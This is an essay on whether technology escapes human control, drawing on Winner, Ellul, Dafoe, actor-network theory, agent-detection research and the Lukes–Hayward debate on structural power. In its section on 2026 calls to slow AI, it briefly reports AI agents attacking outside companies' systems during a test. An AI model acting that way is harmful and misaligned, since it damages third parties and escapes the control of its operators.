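In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner complained that social scientists would show how a technology was changing society and then leave "mankind" to decide whether the result was good or bad. He doubted that mankind was in a position to decide. His central question, quoted in the blog post *Reframing Technocracy* on The Frailest Thing, is whether certain conditions govern an advanced technological society no matter who is officially in power.

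*Technological drift* occurs when many innovations have effects their makers did not foresee. The engineers who designed cheap cars wanted cheap transport. Families then moved to suburbs that no tram served, shops followed them, and people without a car found it harder to buy food. Winner adds that the makers of a technology seldom try to prevent such effects, so an "unintended" effect is not necessarily one that anybody tried to avoid. Drift can occur even if everyone has full control over their own small part.

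The *technological imperative* starts from what a technology needs to work. The Society Pages, a sociology website, gives the examples of cars, which need roads, petrol and traffic control, and electricity, which needs generators, power lines and companies to run them. A society that wants the technology must supply what Winner calls "the entire set of means to the means". A society could still give up its cars and stop maintaining the roads, so this necessity is conditional. But each supporting system makes that harder, and even people who have never owned a car come to depend on food that arrives by road.

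In *reverse adaptation*, people change their ends to suit the means they have. Mars Hill Audio, introducing an excerpt from the book, connects the idea with the sociologist Robert Merton's remark that technique turns means into ends. Suppose the benefits office exists to make sure people in need have enough to live on. Its new software cannot measure this but counts decisions per hour. Managers set targets for that number, promote the staff who meet them, and eventually describe fast decisions as the office's purpose.

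A modeller who uses goal-attainment power could mistake this change for an improvement. Suppose the director has a 30 percent chance of getting enough money to everyone in need, and can be certain of deciding 1,000 claims a week. With ζ = 2 and relief of need as the only goal on the list, her power is log₂ 0.09, or −3.5 bits. If the modeller replaces that goal with the office's new one, her power rises to log₂ 1, or 0 bits, although she can do exactly what she could do before and her empowerment is unchanged.

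### Machines too fast to correct

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was more concerned with speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that a machine might act so fast and so irreversibly that people would not have the information to intervene until it had finished. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall too late to brake, and to the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. He argued that anyone who starts such a machine needs to be sure that its goal is the one they really want. For example, a machine that learns to win a war game on points might do so with a policy that ruins its own country.

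Empowerment can show when control ends. Suppose a trading program sells everything a fund owns in one second, and its operator needs two seconds to notice and press stop. Before the program starts, the operator has 1 bit of empowerment, because they can run it or leave it off. Once it is running, they have 0 bits, because pressing stop makes no difference. In this case we know who started the program and when control was lost, but drift has no such moment.

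### What "beyond control" could mean

Neither Winner's argument nor Wiener's depends on the most dramatic version of the claim, that technology has a will of its own. Ellul's language sometimes suggests this version, but in *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) warned readers not to "anthropologize" technologies.

Ellul comes closer than Winner to claiming that technology follows fixed laws, since he thinks technical progress in modern societies is automatic and irreversible. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) rejects as naive the view that technology develops only from an internal dynamic and then moulds society to fit. He also thinks critics of this view overcorrect if they study only the interests behind a technology, as though the technology itself made no difference.

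Winner's own claim is mainly that nobody controls technological development as a whole. Firms and officials make deliberate choices, but no one decides their combined effect. This is a claim about dispersed power, and it leaves open whether people could control that development if they organised to do so.

People may also be able to steer technology, but those who did would lose to competitors who didn't. Ellul made an early version of this claim when he described the person who keeps to an older method and loses. In this case, how much control people have depends on how strong the competition is and whether they can limit it.

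### Competition between groups

*On Technological Determinism* (2015), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, explains how competition could put the development of technology beyond anyone's control. Dafoe observed that scholars mostly used the phrase "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims, and he proposed a mechanism that would make a version of the idea true. Some technologies make a group richer or stronger in war. Groups that adopt them tend to grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, while groups that refuse tend to shrink, lose their independence or adopt them after all. Eventually most of the surviving groups use the technology, whatever their members would have preferred.

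Suppose the societies that adopt some technology start with 10 percent of the world's output, and their output grows by 5 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 2 percent. The adopters' share rises to 13 percent after ten years and 67 percent after a hundred, although no society has changed its policy. The shares would be the same even if everyone in the adopting societies disliked the technology.

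Dafoe's most important scope condition is scale. Local politics would explain nearly everything about who used the technology in the first decade, but the difference in growth rates would matter more over the whole century, so determinists and their critics can both be right about the same case. The mechanism also requires a technology that gives a real advantage in wealth or war, which a keyboard layout hardly does, and competition strong enough that those who refuse the technology lose out. If the two growth rates were equal, the adopters' share would stay at 10 percent. Geographic isolation, a treaty with effective penalties, or a single government over all the competitors can weaken the competitive pressure. Accounts of gradual disempowerment and of what the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls agent-agnostic processes rely on similar competition.

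A technology can be hard to abandon even without rivals. The historian Thomas Hughes called this *technological momentum*. In his view, society can shape a technical system fairly easily while it is young, but a mature system is harder to change because factories, trained staff and investors depend on it. One of his examples is the dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama, which the US government began during the First World War to power the production of nitrates for explosives. The war ended years before the builders finished. Politicians spent much of the 1920s arguing about what to do with the dam, and in 1933 it became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public programme for electricity and regional development. Much as in reverse adaptation, the dam existed before its lasting purpose, but elected politicians chose that purpose. Hughes did not think momentum was permanent, and he cited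 the changes American car makers had to make after the 1973 oil embargo.

### Bicycles, guns and reactors

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged the assumption that one design is the most efficient. In the 1870s, athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and took nerve to ride, while many women and older men saw it as dangerous. Makers tried many designs, and the low bicycle with air tyres took about two decades to become standard. The air tyre was first meant to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists thought it ugly and unnecessary. They changed their minds when riders who used it started to win races.

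The bicycle is a good counterexample to Ellul, because riders disagreed about what a bicycle was for and so had no shared standard of efficiency. It is a weaker counterexample to Dafoe, because speed alone decides a race, and once air tyres were winning races, the sporting cyclists' other objections mattered little.

Whole societies have also refused technologies. Ellul believed that the ancient Greeks deliberately restrained technique and allowed only modest methods that met material needs. This is doubtful as a general description, since Greeks also built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device for predicting the positions of the Sun and Moon. Japan is a clearer case. Its armies used guns on a large scale in the late sixteenth century, but after the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country they restricted gunmaking, and production fell sharply. The shoguns faced few rivals at home and had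 little contact with foreign armies. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a generation. In 1978 Austrian voters narrowly rejected a nuclear power station their country had already built, and it never opened. Austria could manage without it because it had plenty of hydroelectric power and could buy electricity from its neighbours.

Local choices like these are compatible with selection among groups. Japan's case is close to what Dafoe's mechanism predicts, since the refusal lasted while competition was weak and ended when competition returned. But the argument becomes circular if we call competition weak whenever a refusal succeeds, because then nothing could count against the mechanism. We need a measure of competition that does not depend on whether the refusal succeeds.

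Governments can also change what competition rewards. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed outside the treaty. This gave countries a stronger reason to join. The agreement was easier to reach because chemical companies could develop substitutes.

People are less likely to attempt any of this if they think it is hopeless. Dotson (2015) builds on research into how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and treats that belief as an obstacle to democratic choice. The belief has a similar effect to the claimants' false belief about appeals.

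### The 2026 calls to slow AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said that competition had put them in the position Dafoe describes. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement they signed, says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories were asking for the option to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. He also reproduces Andrew Trask's count, in which they made up about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although they included several chief scientists.

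In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies' systems during a test. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

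Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. The statements also fit the assurance game. The table scores the possible results for one of two companies, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| The company's choice | Prisoner's dilemma, rival slows | Prisoner's dilemma, rival races | Assurance game, rival slows | Assurance game, rival races |
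|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so an agreement to slow down needs penalties. In the assurance game, the company would rather slow down if it could be sure that its rival would too, so a reliable way to check may be enough. John Schulman, one of the signatories, hoped the July statement would help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate, and Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company to verify its commitments. Common knowledge and outside evaluators would both help most in an assurance game. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by November Amodei was calling for legislation as the only way to make every company comply, which suggests that he expected some to race regardless.

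The companies have slowed a little on their own. OpenAI paused model training after its agents' attack, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. The claim that they "cannot afford to" slow down can therefore only apply to long delays. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that in theory the companies could slow down at any time, but list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. The pace is also partly a matter of preference. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers stopping or pausing AI development undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

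Public statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do under binding limits, since a company risks little by asking for rules that the government may never pass. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Until a government imposes limits, it will be hard to distinguish a company that competition prevents from slowing down alone from one that prefers to race.

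Empowerment can at least describe the position of a company that wants to slow down. If the technology advances at full speed whenever any one of five companies races, a company has 0 bits of empowerment over the speed of development while the other four race. It has 1 bit if the other four would slow down, because it can decide alone whether development continues at full speed. An agreement to slow down would therefore give each company the power to undo the slowdown by itself.

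In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI credit competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, but competition also puts any company that slows down at a disadvantage. Amodei thinks it can also push companies towards safety. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can spread safety measures in the way Dafoe thought economic and military competition spreads technologies. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

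## Actor-network theory and agency shared with things

In the 1980s the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour and their British colleague John Law developed *actor-network theory*. It drops the assumption, usual in disputes about whether society controls technology, that we can tell the two apart. They thought that to explain how a few people come to control many others, a sociologist has to follow the machines, documents, animals and sea currents involved as closely as the people.

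### How an actor becomes large

Latour and Callon (1981), in *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*, asked how some actors become so much bigger than others. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes had imagined a contract in which a multitude authorises one sovereign to speak for it. Latour and Callon kept the idea of a spokesman but not the contract. In their account, a state or a large company differs from an individual only because it has come to speak for many others and has made that arrangement last. A dominant baboon has to keep renewing its alliances by grooming and fighting, whereas people can also use walls, uniforms and written accounts, which still work when nobody is attending to them.

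*Networks*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, traces two terms in actor-network theory to their sources. *Actant* comes from A. J. Greimas, who studied how stories work, and covers anything, human or not, that affects the course of events. *Translation* comes from the philosopher Michel Serres. In the theory, it means that one actor redefines what others want and comes to speak for them.

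Translation can fail. In 1973 the French electricity company EDF proposed an electric car and described the society that would use it. *The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power* (Mladenović and Prodanović, 2026) recounts that the plan assigned Renault to build the bodywork. When Renault withdrew to pursue its own idea of the car industry's future, EDF could no longer speak for the company.

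### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, studied a smaller case in detail. By the early 1970s scallops had nearly disappeared from the waters off Brest in Brittany, and catches were falling in St Brieuc Bay. Three marine biologists had seen a Japanese method in which larvae anchor themselves to fine net bags hung in the sea and grow there out of reach of predators. They wanted to try it in the bay, but the local scallops were a different species and nobody knew whether their larvae anchored.

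The biologists first defined the problem in a way that made them indispensable, a stage Callon calls *problematisation*. Fishermen wanted a long-term income, other scientists wanted knowledge, and the scallops had to survive. The biologists argued that all of this depended on finding out how the larvae anchor. Their research became an *obligatory passage point*, something others must go through to get what they want. SWIFT is also an obligatory passage point for banks, but it already carried their messages, whereas the biologists had only a proposal.

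In the next stage, *interessement*, the biologists tried to cut each ally off from competing influences. The net bags protected larvae from starfish, strong currents and the fishermen's dredges. With the fishermen's representatives, the biologists relied on meetings and on graphs of the shrinking stock.

*Enrolment* occurs when the others accept the roles offered to them. The larvae anchored best where the tidal currents were weakest, and they grew more slowly on straw and broom, which stopped water from circulating. The biologists adjusted their collectors accordingly. Other scientists agreed that the anchorages were not accidental, provided the biologists acknowledged earlier research. The fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

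The last stage, *mobilisation*, depends on a few representing many. About a hundred larvae represented every scallop in the bay, and a few delegates the fishermen. Callon compares counting larvae to counting votes, since either can entitle somebody to speak for a silent population. When the biologists presented their results at Brest in November 1974, they spoke for the scallops, the fishermen and their fellow specialists.

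The biologists then lost their allies. In later years the collectors stayed empty, and the biologists blamed currents, water temperature, predators and disease. One Christmas Eve fishermen dredged the protected area where the first batch was growing, despite what their representatives had agreed. Other scientists, the biologists' laboratory director and their funders became sceptical. Callon's account of the biologists ends with them redesigning their collectors and campaigning to educate the fishermen. The wider effort continued, and he notes that by 1984 the fishermen earned about £25,000 a year for five hours' work a week over six months. He credits this income to the alliances around the scallops.

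The study is good evidence that the biologists' influence depended on larvae as well as on people. Three identifiable people set out to gain that influence, so the study does not describe agentless power. Latour (1999) later denied that the "network" in the theory's name meant an anonymous field of forces.

### Why people pass an order on

Latour (1986), in *The power of associations*, starts from a paradox. Someone who has power has not yet made anything happen, and when they exercise it, other people do the work. On the usual view, which he calls the diffusion model, an order keeps moving because of its initial push, so only delays and resistance need explaining. On Latour's translation model, an order travels only as far as people carry it, and each of them alters it to suit their own plans. For example, a minister orders a border crossing closed. A director who wants to protect trade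 passes the order on with an exemption for lorries, and a guard who wants to go home closes the barrier an hour early.

Latour thinks that when we call the minister powerful because the crossing closed, we are only naming what the director, the guard and the others did, so the minister's power cannot explain the closure. Empowerment fits this view, because the minister's 0.71 bits in the earlier example came from a transition rule that already included the officials' behaviour. The figure summarises their cooperation without explaining it. Latour goes too far if he means that power can never help to explain obedience. Orders that took effect last month help to explain why officials obey this month, through the expectations that Parsons described.

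Latour applied the same reversal to society as a whole. *Vers une géographie des associations hétérogènes* (Tollis, 2012) opens with Latour's line that society "is not what holds us together, it is what is held together". In his view, things do much of the holding together.

### A door that closes itself

Latour's best-known example is a door closer. A door keeps out the cold only if people shut it behind them. The manager of a building can put up a notice, hire a porter or fit a mechanical closer. Latour suggests seeing what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without the closer, every visitor would have to remember to shut the door, or a porter would have to stand beside it all day. Handing a task to a thing in this way is *delegation*.

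A task changes when it passes from a person to a thing. A porter can hold the door for somebody carrying a wardrobe. A stiff automatic door closer pushes back against everyone with the same force, so the door is hardest to use for small children, frail people and removal workers, whom the building's manager may never have considered.

### One formula for people and currents

Callon's rule of *generalised symmetry* requires the analyst to describe people and nature in the same vocabulary. He warns readers not to mistake this for anthropomorphism. The reasons for a scallop's behaviour, whether genetic or divine, do not matter to his account.

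The formula for empowerment is just as symmetrical, because we can calculate a channel's capacity for any variable, human or not. In an invented version of the scallop case, a collector fills only if the biologists use a good material and the current is weak. The current is weak half the time, whatever the biologists do. Choosing between a good and a poor material then gives the biologists log₂ 1.25, or 0.32, bits of empowerment. If they use the good material half the time, the current also has 0.32 bits. If we treat the biologists and the current as one agent that sets both variables, it has 1 bit.

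Before applying the formula, the modeller has to choose which of these three agents to measure, and so where to draw the boundary. But Callon tells the observer not to fix actors' identities while they are still being negotiated. In November 1974 the biologists, the delegates and the anchored larvae seemed to act as a unit, but soon afterwards they no longer did. A modeller could redraw the boundary after each change, but would have to learn about the change from a study like Callon's.

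Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, shows how a badly chosen boundary can mislead. In one test case, an outside timetable drives events. If the modeller wrongly enters the timetable as the agent's own action, the agent scores 1 bit instead of the correct 0. The current's 0.32 bits is a similar case, because it measures how far the result depends on the current, which nothing chooses. Tsiokos therefore separates being an agent from making a difference. His agents must persist as recognisable units and be able to stay within safe limits with the resources they have. The results still depend on what the modeller counts as outside the agent and on the length of time considered.

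### What would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to identify agents by experiment instead of assuming in advance which systems are agents. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

Their example is a mouse on ice, which steps left or right and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. Some cheese has a 90 percent chance of being on the right, so stepping right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time and stepping left 30 percent. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it steps left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A further experiment separates the mouse's ends from its means. If its position no longer affects whether it gets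 the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

Thermostats are a less clear case. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. The door closer passes Latour's test, because people would have to do its work if it were gone, but it fails Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would go on pushing even if pushing began to hold the door open. In that case, the manager would have it replaced. Similarly, a scallop larva that anchors by a fixed reflex is not an agent, though the larva together with natural selection might be.

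The method still requires drawing boundaries. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes, and that a coarser choice of variables may affect whether the method finds any agents. Their procedure also merges a human and a robot into a single agent if the two share the same goal, which they regard as an error to fix in later work. An actor-network theorist might accept the merged agent, at least while the alliance lasted.

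Later work has said more about what an agent must know than about where its boundary lies. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that a system that keeps choosing well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. An observer can recover this model from the system's choices. Suppose we don't know how often the mouse's cheese is normally on the right. The experimenters move it to the left in a growing share of trials, and the mouse knows the share. If the mouse switches to stepping left when the share reaches about 44 percent, the two sides must be about equally likely at that point. The cheese must therefore normally be on the right about 90 percent of the time, because 90 percent of the remaining 56 percent is about half.

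Legal writers Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a looser test in *The Digital Gorilla*. They want policy to treat some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, states and enterprises, because such systems already decide matters such as loan approvals with little human involvement. They say this is a claim about function and does not make the systems persons. A credit-scoring model that is no longer trained could meet their standard and still fail the test of Kenton and colleagues, since it would rate applicants the same way even if lenders began refusing everyone with a high score, while the company that trained it would adapt.

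### Spokesmen, outsiders and blame

In 1992 the sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected that a sociologist has no independent way of knowing what scallops do. Callon worked from articles, reports, records of meetings and about twenty interviews, so what he knew about the larvae came from the biologists and their colleagues. Giving the larvae a part in the story therefore restores authority to the scientists whose authority he wanted to explain. Callon and Latour replied that the objection assumes a single scale, on which sociologists must credit to nature whatever they do not credit to society. They wanted to observe how people sort things into nature and society.

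This explains why Callon never says whether the larvae really anchor. It helps less with the empty collectors, since he can only repeat the biologists' guesses about them. His account also isn't quite symmetrical, because he writes that the fishermen who raided the reserve could not resist the temptation of a huge catch, but offers no explanation of his own for what the larvae did.

Langdon Winner complained in 1993 that studies of this kind follow the people who shape a technology and neglect those who are affected by it but had no say in it. Callon's method is open to this criticism, since he says he included only actors whom the three biologists had themselves invoked. A study that followed the lenders and the seller of the credit score in the same way might leave out the residents of the poor district, whereas a modeller using an agent-indexed measure could still calculate their loss.

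Other critics want more attention to lasting inequality. *What has become of critique* argues that treating all actors on one level is a poor way to study social structures and centres of power, and Mladenović and Prodanović find the theory's account of domination underdeveloped. Latour answered that domination is what needs explaining. A sociologist who cites "structure" as its cause has not shown which documents, devices and people keep it going, and so cannot say where anyone might break it. This is a fair demand, but a study can meet it and still leave out the people who lose, unless the sociologist decides to look for them.

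The theory also seems to spread blame too widely. On the question of whether guns or people kill, Latour argued that responsibility belongs to the person and the gun together, since each changes what the other can do. That is a reasonable account of how a shooting happens, but blame is partly a way of getting someone to act differently. If a stiff door knocks over a frail visitor, it is useful to complain to the manager, who can have the spring loosened, but not to the door closer.

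## Whether power must belong to someone

Hayward and Lukes end their dialogue on power with a scene from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939). A tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to flatten his house. The driver replies that another man would take his place, that his orders come from the bank, and that the bank gets its orders from the East. Maybe, he says, there is nobody to shoot. Lukes thinks the farmer is subject to power only if someone along this chain could have acted otherwise, while Hayward thinks he is subject to power even if no one could have.

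### What societies consist of, and what explains them

The disagreement resembles an older one about *methodological individualism*, the rule that social scientists must explain social phenomena as the results of individuals' actions, and explain those actions by the individuals' beliefs and aims. The German sociologist Max Weber set it out in *Economy and Society* (1922). He accepted that people say a bank makes plans or suffers losses, but he wanted sociologists to treat the bank as the outcome of particular people's acts. His reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, was that we can understand an action, such as apologising for a cough, through its motive, while the cough itself is only behaviour.

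The philosopher J.W.N. Watkins later distinguished "rock-bottom" explanations, which go down to individuals, from "half-way" ones, such as explaining unemployment by inflation. He granted that a half-way explanation need not be false or meaningless. Critics then asked why social scientists should always go further if a half-way explanation is good enough for their purpose.

Methodological individualism does not imply that somebody has power over every outcome. The economist Friedrich Hayek, who defended it, described how a path forms in a wood. The first walker takes the easiest way through and flattens it slightly, so the next walker is more likely to go the same way. Each walker chooses a route deliberately, but nobody designs the path. Steinbeck's farmer could likewise have a complete explanation of his eviction in terms of individuals, even if none of them had power over it.

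The rule is also distinct from *ontological individualism*, the claim that facts about individuals settle all the social facts. List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, accept that political phenomena result from individuals' attitudes and behaviour, but deny that explanations must always be about individuals. In their view, an explanation needs to refer to institutions or other social wholes when a social regularity would persist despite changes in the individuals who produce it. The driver's need for a wage explains only why he was the one who flattened the house, while the bank's demand for profit explains why the house would have come down whoever was driving.

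An individualist can reply that this explanation is still about individuals, only typical ones, since any driver who needed the wage would have done the same. Bulle and Di Iorio make a similar point when they interview Lukes in *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*. They say Weber wrote about typical actors, such as the Calvinist entrepreneur, and did not need their biographies. Lukes is sympathetic, although he once dismissed methodological individualism as "futile linguistic purism" that would let us talk about the bank teller but not the bank. He accepts that structures explain a great deal and objects only to calling their effects power, so his reason for tying power to agents is evidently not a belief that all explanations must be about individuals.

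Ontological individualism has critics too. Brian Epstein argues in *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* that it is false unless it is weakened to merely the claim that everything is physical. For example, a fire at night can make a property company insolvent before anyone knows about it, which changes a fact about the company without changing anyone's beliefs or actions. Francesco Guala defends the doctrine in *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, arguing that such objections come from the metaphysics of ordinary objects and lose their force once we look at what social scientists study. Neither argument depends on whether anyone holds power over the company.

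### Lukes and Hayward on American housing

Lukes and Hayward test their views on the older cities of the United States, where poor and black residents have long struggled to find decent, affordable homes. Lukes attributes power to identifiable people who, separately or together, could have made a difference. In his view, a landlord who turns away black tenants has power, and so does an official who does nothing about a problem they have not noticed. But people who could not have acted otherwise are powerless and merely pass on the effects of the structure around them.

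Lukes wants to keep the link between power and responsibility partly because it stops powerful people from blaming "the system". After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. Michigan's governor wanted Warren Evans, a sheriff in the state, to wait for a formal request before sending food and rescuers, but Evans refused. Lukes uses such cases to show that people disagree about where structural limits lie. But a sheriff who sends supplies takes a smaller legal risk than a defence secretary who sends troops, so Evans's decision is weak evidence about what Rumsfeld could have done.

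Hayward sees power as a network of social boundaries that limits everyone, including those who benefit from it. She developed this view in *De-Facing Power* (1998), which compares a city school with one in an affluent suburb. In the dialogue she applies this view to the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that insured the mortgages on almost a third of new American homes between the 1930s and early 1960s. African-Americans received under 2 percent of these mortgages. Lukes can easily name the officials responsible. But the agency also favoured white buyers in racially exclusive neighbourhoods, which gave them a financial interest in keeping those neighbourhoods exclusive.

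By 2008 no federal agency discriminated in mortgage lending, yet families who simply wanted good schools and low taxes still maintained the old residential pattern through their choices of where to live. Hayward argues that the resulting limits on poorer families are as much a human product as a landlord's refusal, and just as open to change. She therefore wants theorists to study these limits as power, regardless of who made them.

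Lukes and Hayward agree on more than this suggests. Lukes accepts that people should contest unjust constraints even when nobody is to blame for them, and Hayward accepts that talk of structure can help the guilty escape blame. Both use the concept of political responsibility, which Hayward takes from the philosopher Iris Marion Young. It holds that people who together produce an unjust outcome may share a duty to change it, even if none of them did anything wrong. For example, a couple who moved to the suburbs for the schools need not feel guilty, but they may have a duty to support fairer housing laws.

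Lukes extends political responsibility to officials who did not cause a problem but could help to solve it, and calls them "responsible and thus powerful". This gets the order wrong, because they are powerful because they can help. As Lukes notes, a person can be legally responsible for a bankruptcy they did nothing to cause. A housing minister without a budget may likewise have to answer for high rents she cannot lower.

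A hypothetical region illustrates the remaining disagreement. Ten suburbs ban blocks of flats, and 3,000 poor families in the nearby city want to live closer to the suburbs' jobs. If one suburb lifted its ban, builders would put up 150 flats, enough for 5 percent of the families. If all ten did, half the families could move. The state legislature could overrule all ten suburbs at once.

On Lukes's view, the legislature has most of the power and each suburban council has a little, even if councillors who voted to lift the ban would lose their seats. Hayward would also ask why they would lose their seats. Perhaps local property taxes pay for the schools, so homeowners expect to pay more if poorer families arrive. Lukes can count this as a structural limit on the councillors' power, and he and Hayward could easily support the same reforms.

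Lukes and Hayward differ more if the suburbs lift their bans but richer households outbid the families for every flat. For Lukes, the bidders do not exercise power over the families if the bidders could not realistically have changed the result, alone or together. But he would still find power if a government could have built more homes, as governments in wealthy countries usually can. His category of purely structural harm may therefore be quite small. Hayward would include the bidding itself in a study of power, which matters if the best remedy is to change what the bidders gain from living apart.

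### Officials and the system

Marxists had a similar argument about government officials. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), the British political scientist Ralph Miliband showed that ministers, judges and senior civil servants in Western countries tended to share their social background with business leaders. The Greek political theorist Nicos Poulantzas replied in the *New Left Review* that this shared background was an effect and not a cause. He thought the state would serve the capitalist class because of the state's place in the system, and would do so best when capitalists stayed out of office. Miliband called this "structural super-determinism" and objected that it left no real difference between a constitutional government and a fascist one.

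One way to test the two views is to see whether policy changes when the officials do. If ministers from poor families replaced ministers from rich ones and policy stayed the same, that would support Poulantzas. In Lindblom's account, this could happen because investors would react to a higher profits tax in the same way whoever introduced it. But governments that depend on private investment still differ widely in how much they tax and spend. The evidence therefore gives more support to the view that the system constrains officials than to the view that they make no difference.

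The *agent-structure problem* is the question of how to describe people and structures without reducing one to the other. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens answered it in *The Constitution of Society* (1984) by defining structure as the rules and resources that people use when they act, and that they reproduce by using them. An English speaker, for example, relies on the rules of grammar and helps maintain them, usually without meaning to. For Giddens, an agent is someone who can make some difference to events, so every agent has at least a little power.

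The political scientist Alexander Wendt brought the problem into the study of international relations in a 1987 article. He complained that one leading theory took states as given and another took the world economy as given, so neither could explain its own starting point. He proposed using structural analysis to explain what states could do and historical analysis to explain what they actually did. On this approach, the suburbs' tax system explains why keeping the ban appeals to councillors, but only the history of a particular council can explain why it voted as it did.

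The sociologist Margaret Archer objected that Giddens tied people and structures too closely together, since people inherit structures that they did not make. One of her examples was a literacy campaign in which people who can read teach those who cannot. If each reader teaches one other person a year, a country where 5 percent of people can read needs five years to reach everyone, while one that starts at 25 percent needs two. Today's teachers do all the teaching in both countries, but the time it takes depends on the percentage they inherited from earlier generations. A formal model separates inherited structure from action by including the percentage in the present state and the teaching in the agents' actions.

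### Gaining without power

Inherited structures also benefit people who do nothing to maintain them. The political scientist Keith Dowding, building on Barry's distinction between luck and power, called this *systematic luck* in *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991). Luck is systematic when it comes with a position in society, as when governments adopt policies that firms like before any firm asks. Dowding thought capitalists also had power, because they can lobby and bargain, but he did not think their benefits alone proved it.

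Suppose the ban on flats adds $30,000 to the price of every suburban house. A homeowner who votes against the ban gains as much as one who votes for it. If we inferred people's power from their gains, we would have to say that the opponent is as powerful as the supporter, and that both are more powerful than a tenant who spends every weekend campaigning.

Dowding's distinction between luck and power works less well for the owners as a group. If they make up most of the electorate, they can keep or end the ban by voting together. The distinction doesn't tell us whether to treat them as individuals, who are merely lucky, or as a group, which has power. It helps to ask whether the owners could realistically organise. A homeowners' association with a mailing list is much closer to being able to use this power than a thousand strangers are. Luck can also turn into power, since an owner can borrow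 against the extra $30,000 to pay for a campaign.

### Domination without a dominator

Whether power needs a holder affects what people can claim against one another. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit, who belongs to the tradition that Oberman's guaranteed value follows, defined domination as one party's capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another's choices. So even a kind landlord dominates a tenant he could evict at will. Pettit allows the dominator to be a company or another group, but insists that it must be an agent of some sort, which rules out a system. On this view, the shortage of flats in the invented region does not itself dominate anyone, but it makes each landlord's threat of eviction more serious, because a tenant who loses her home has fewer places to go.

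Dorothea Gädeke loosens this requirement in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020). A mugger in a park can interfere with a passer-by, but no social practice supports his position, so Gädeke denies that he dominates his victim. A landlord has lasting power over tenants because property law, courts and other people's expectations support him. Gädeke also recognises systemic domination, in which such practices leave people subordinate although no particular person dominates them. A poor family staying with relatives has no landlord, but on Gädeke's approach we can still call it dominated if the law and the housing market would put it at the mercy of any landlord it found.

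In *The Capitalist Cage* (2021), Nicholas Vrousalis keeps the dominators but adds another party to the relation. A worker may be free to leave any particular employer but still need to work for one. He argues that employers' power depends partly on "regulators", people who uphold it by following their ordinary roles and norms. In the housing case, these could include the bailiff who carries out an eviction and the bank that asks for a previous landlord's reference. They need not want to help landlords dominate anyone.

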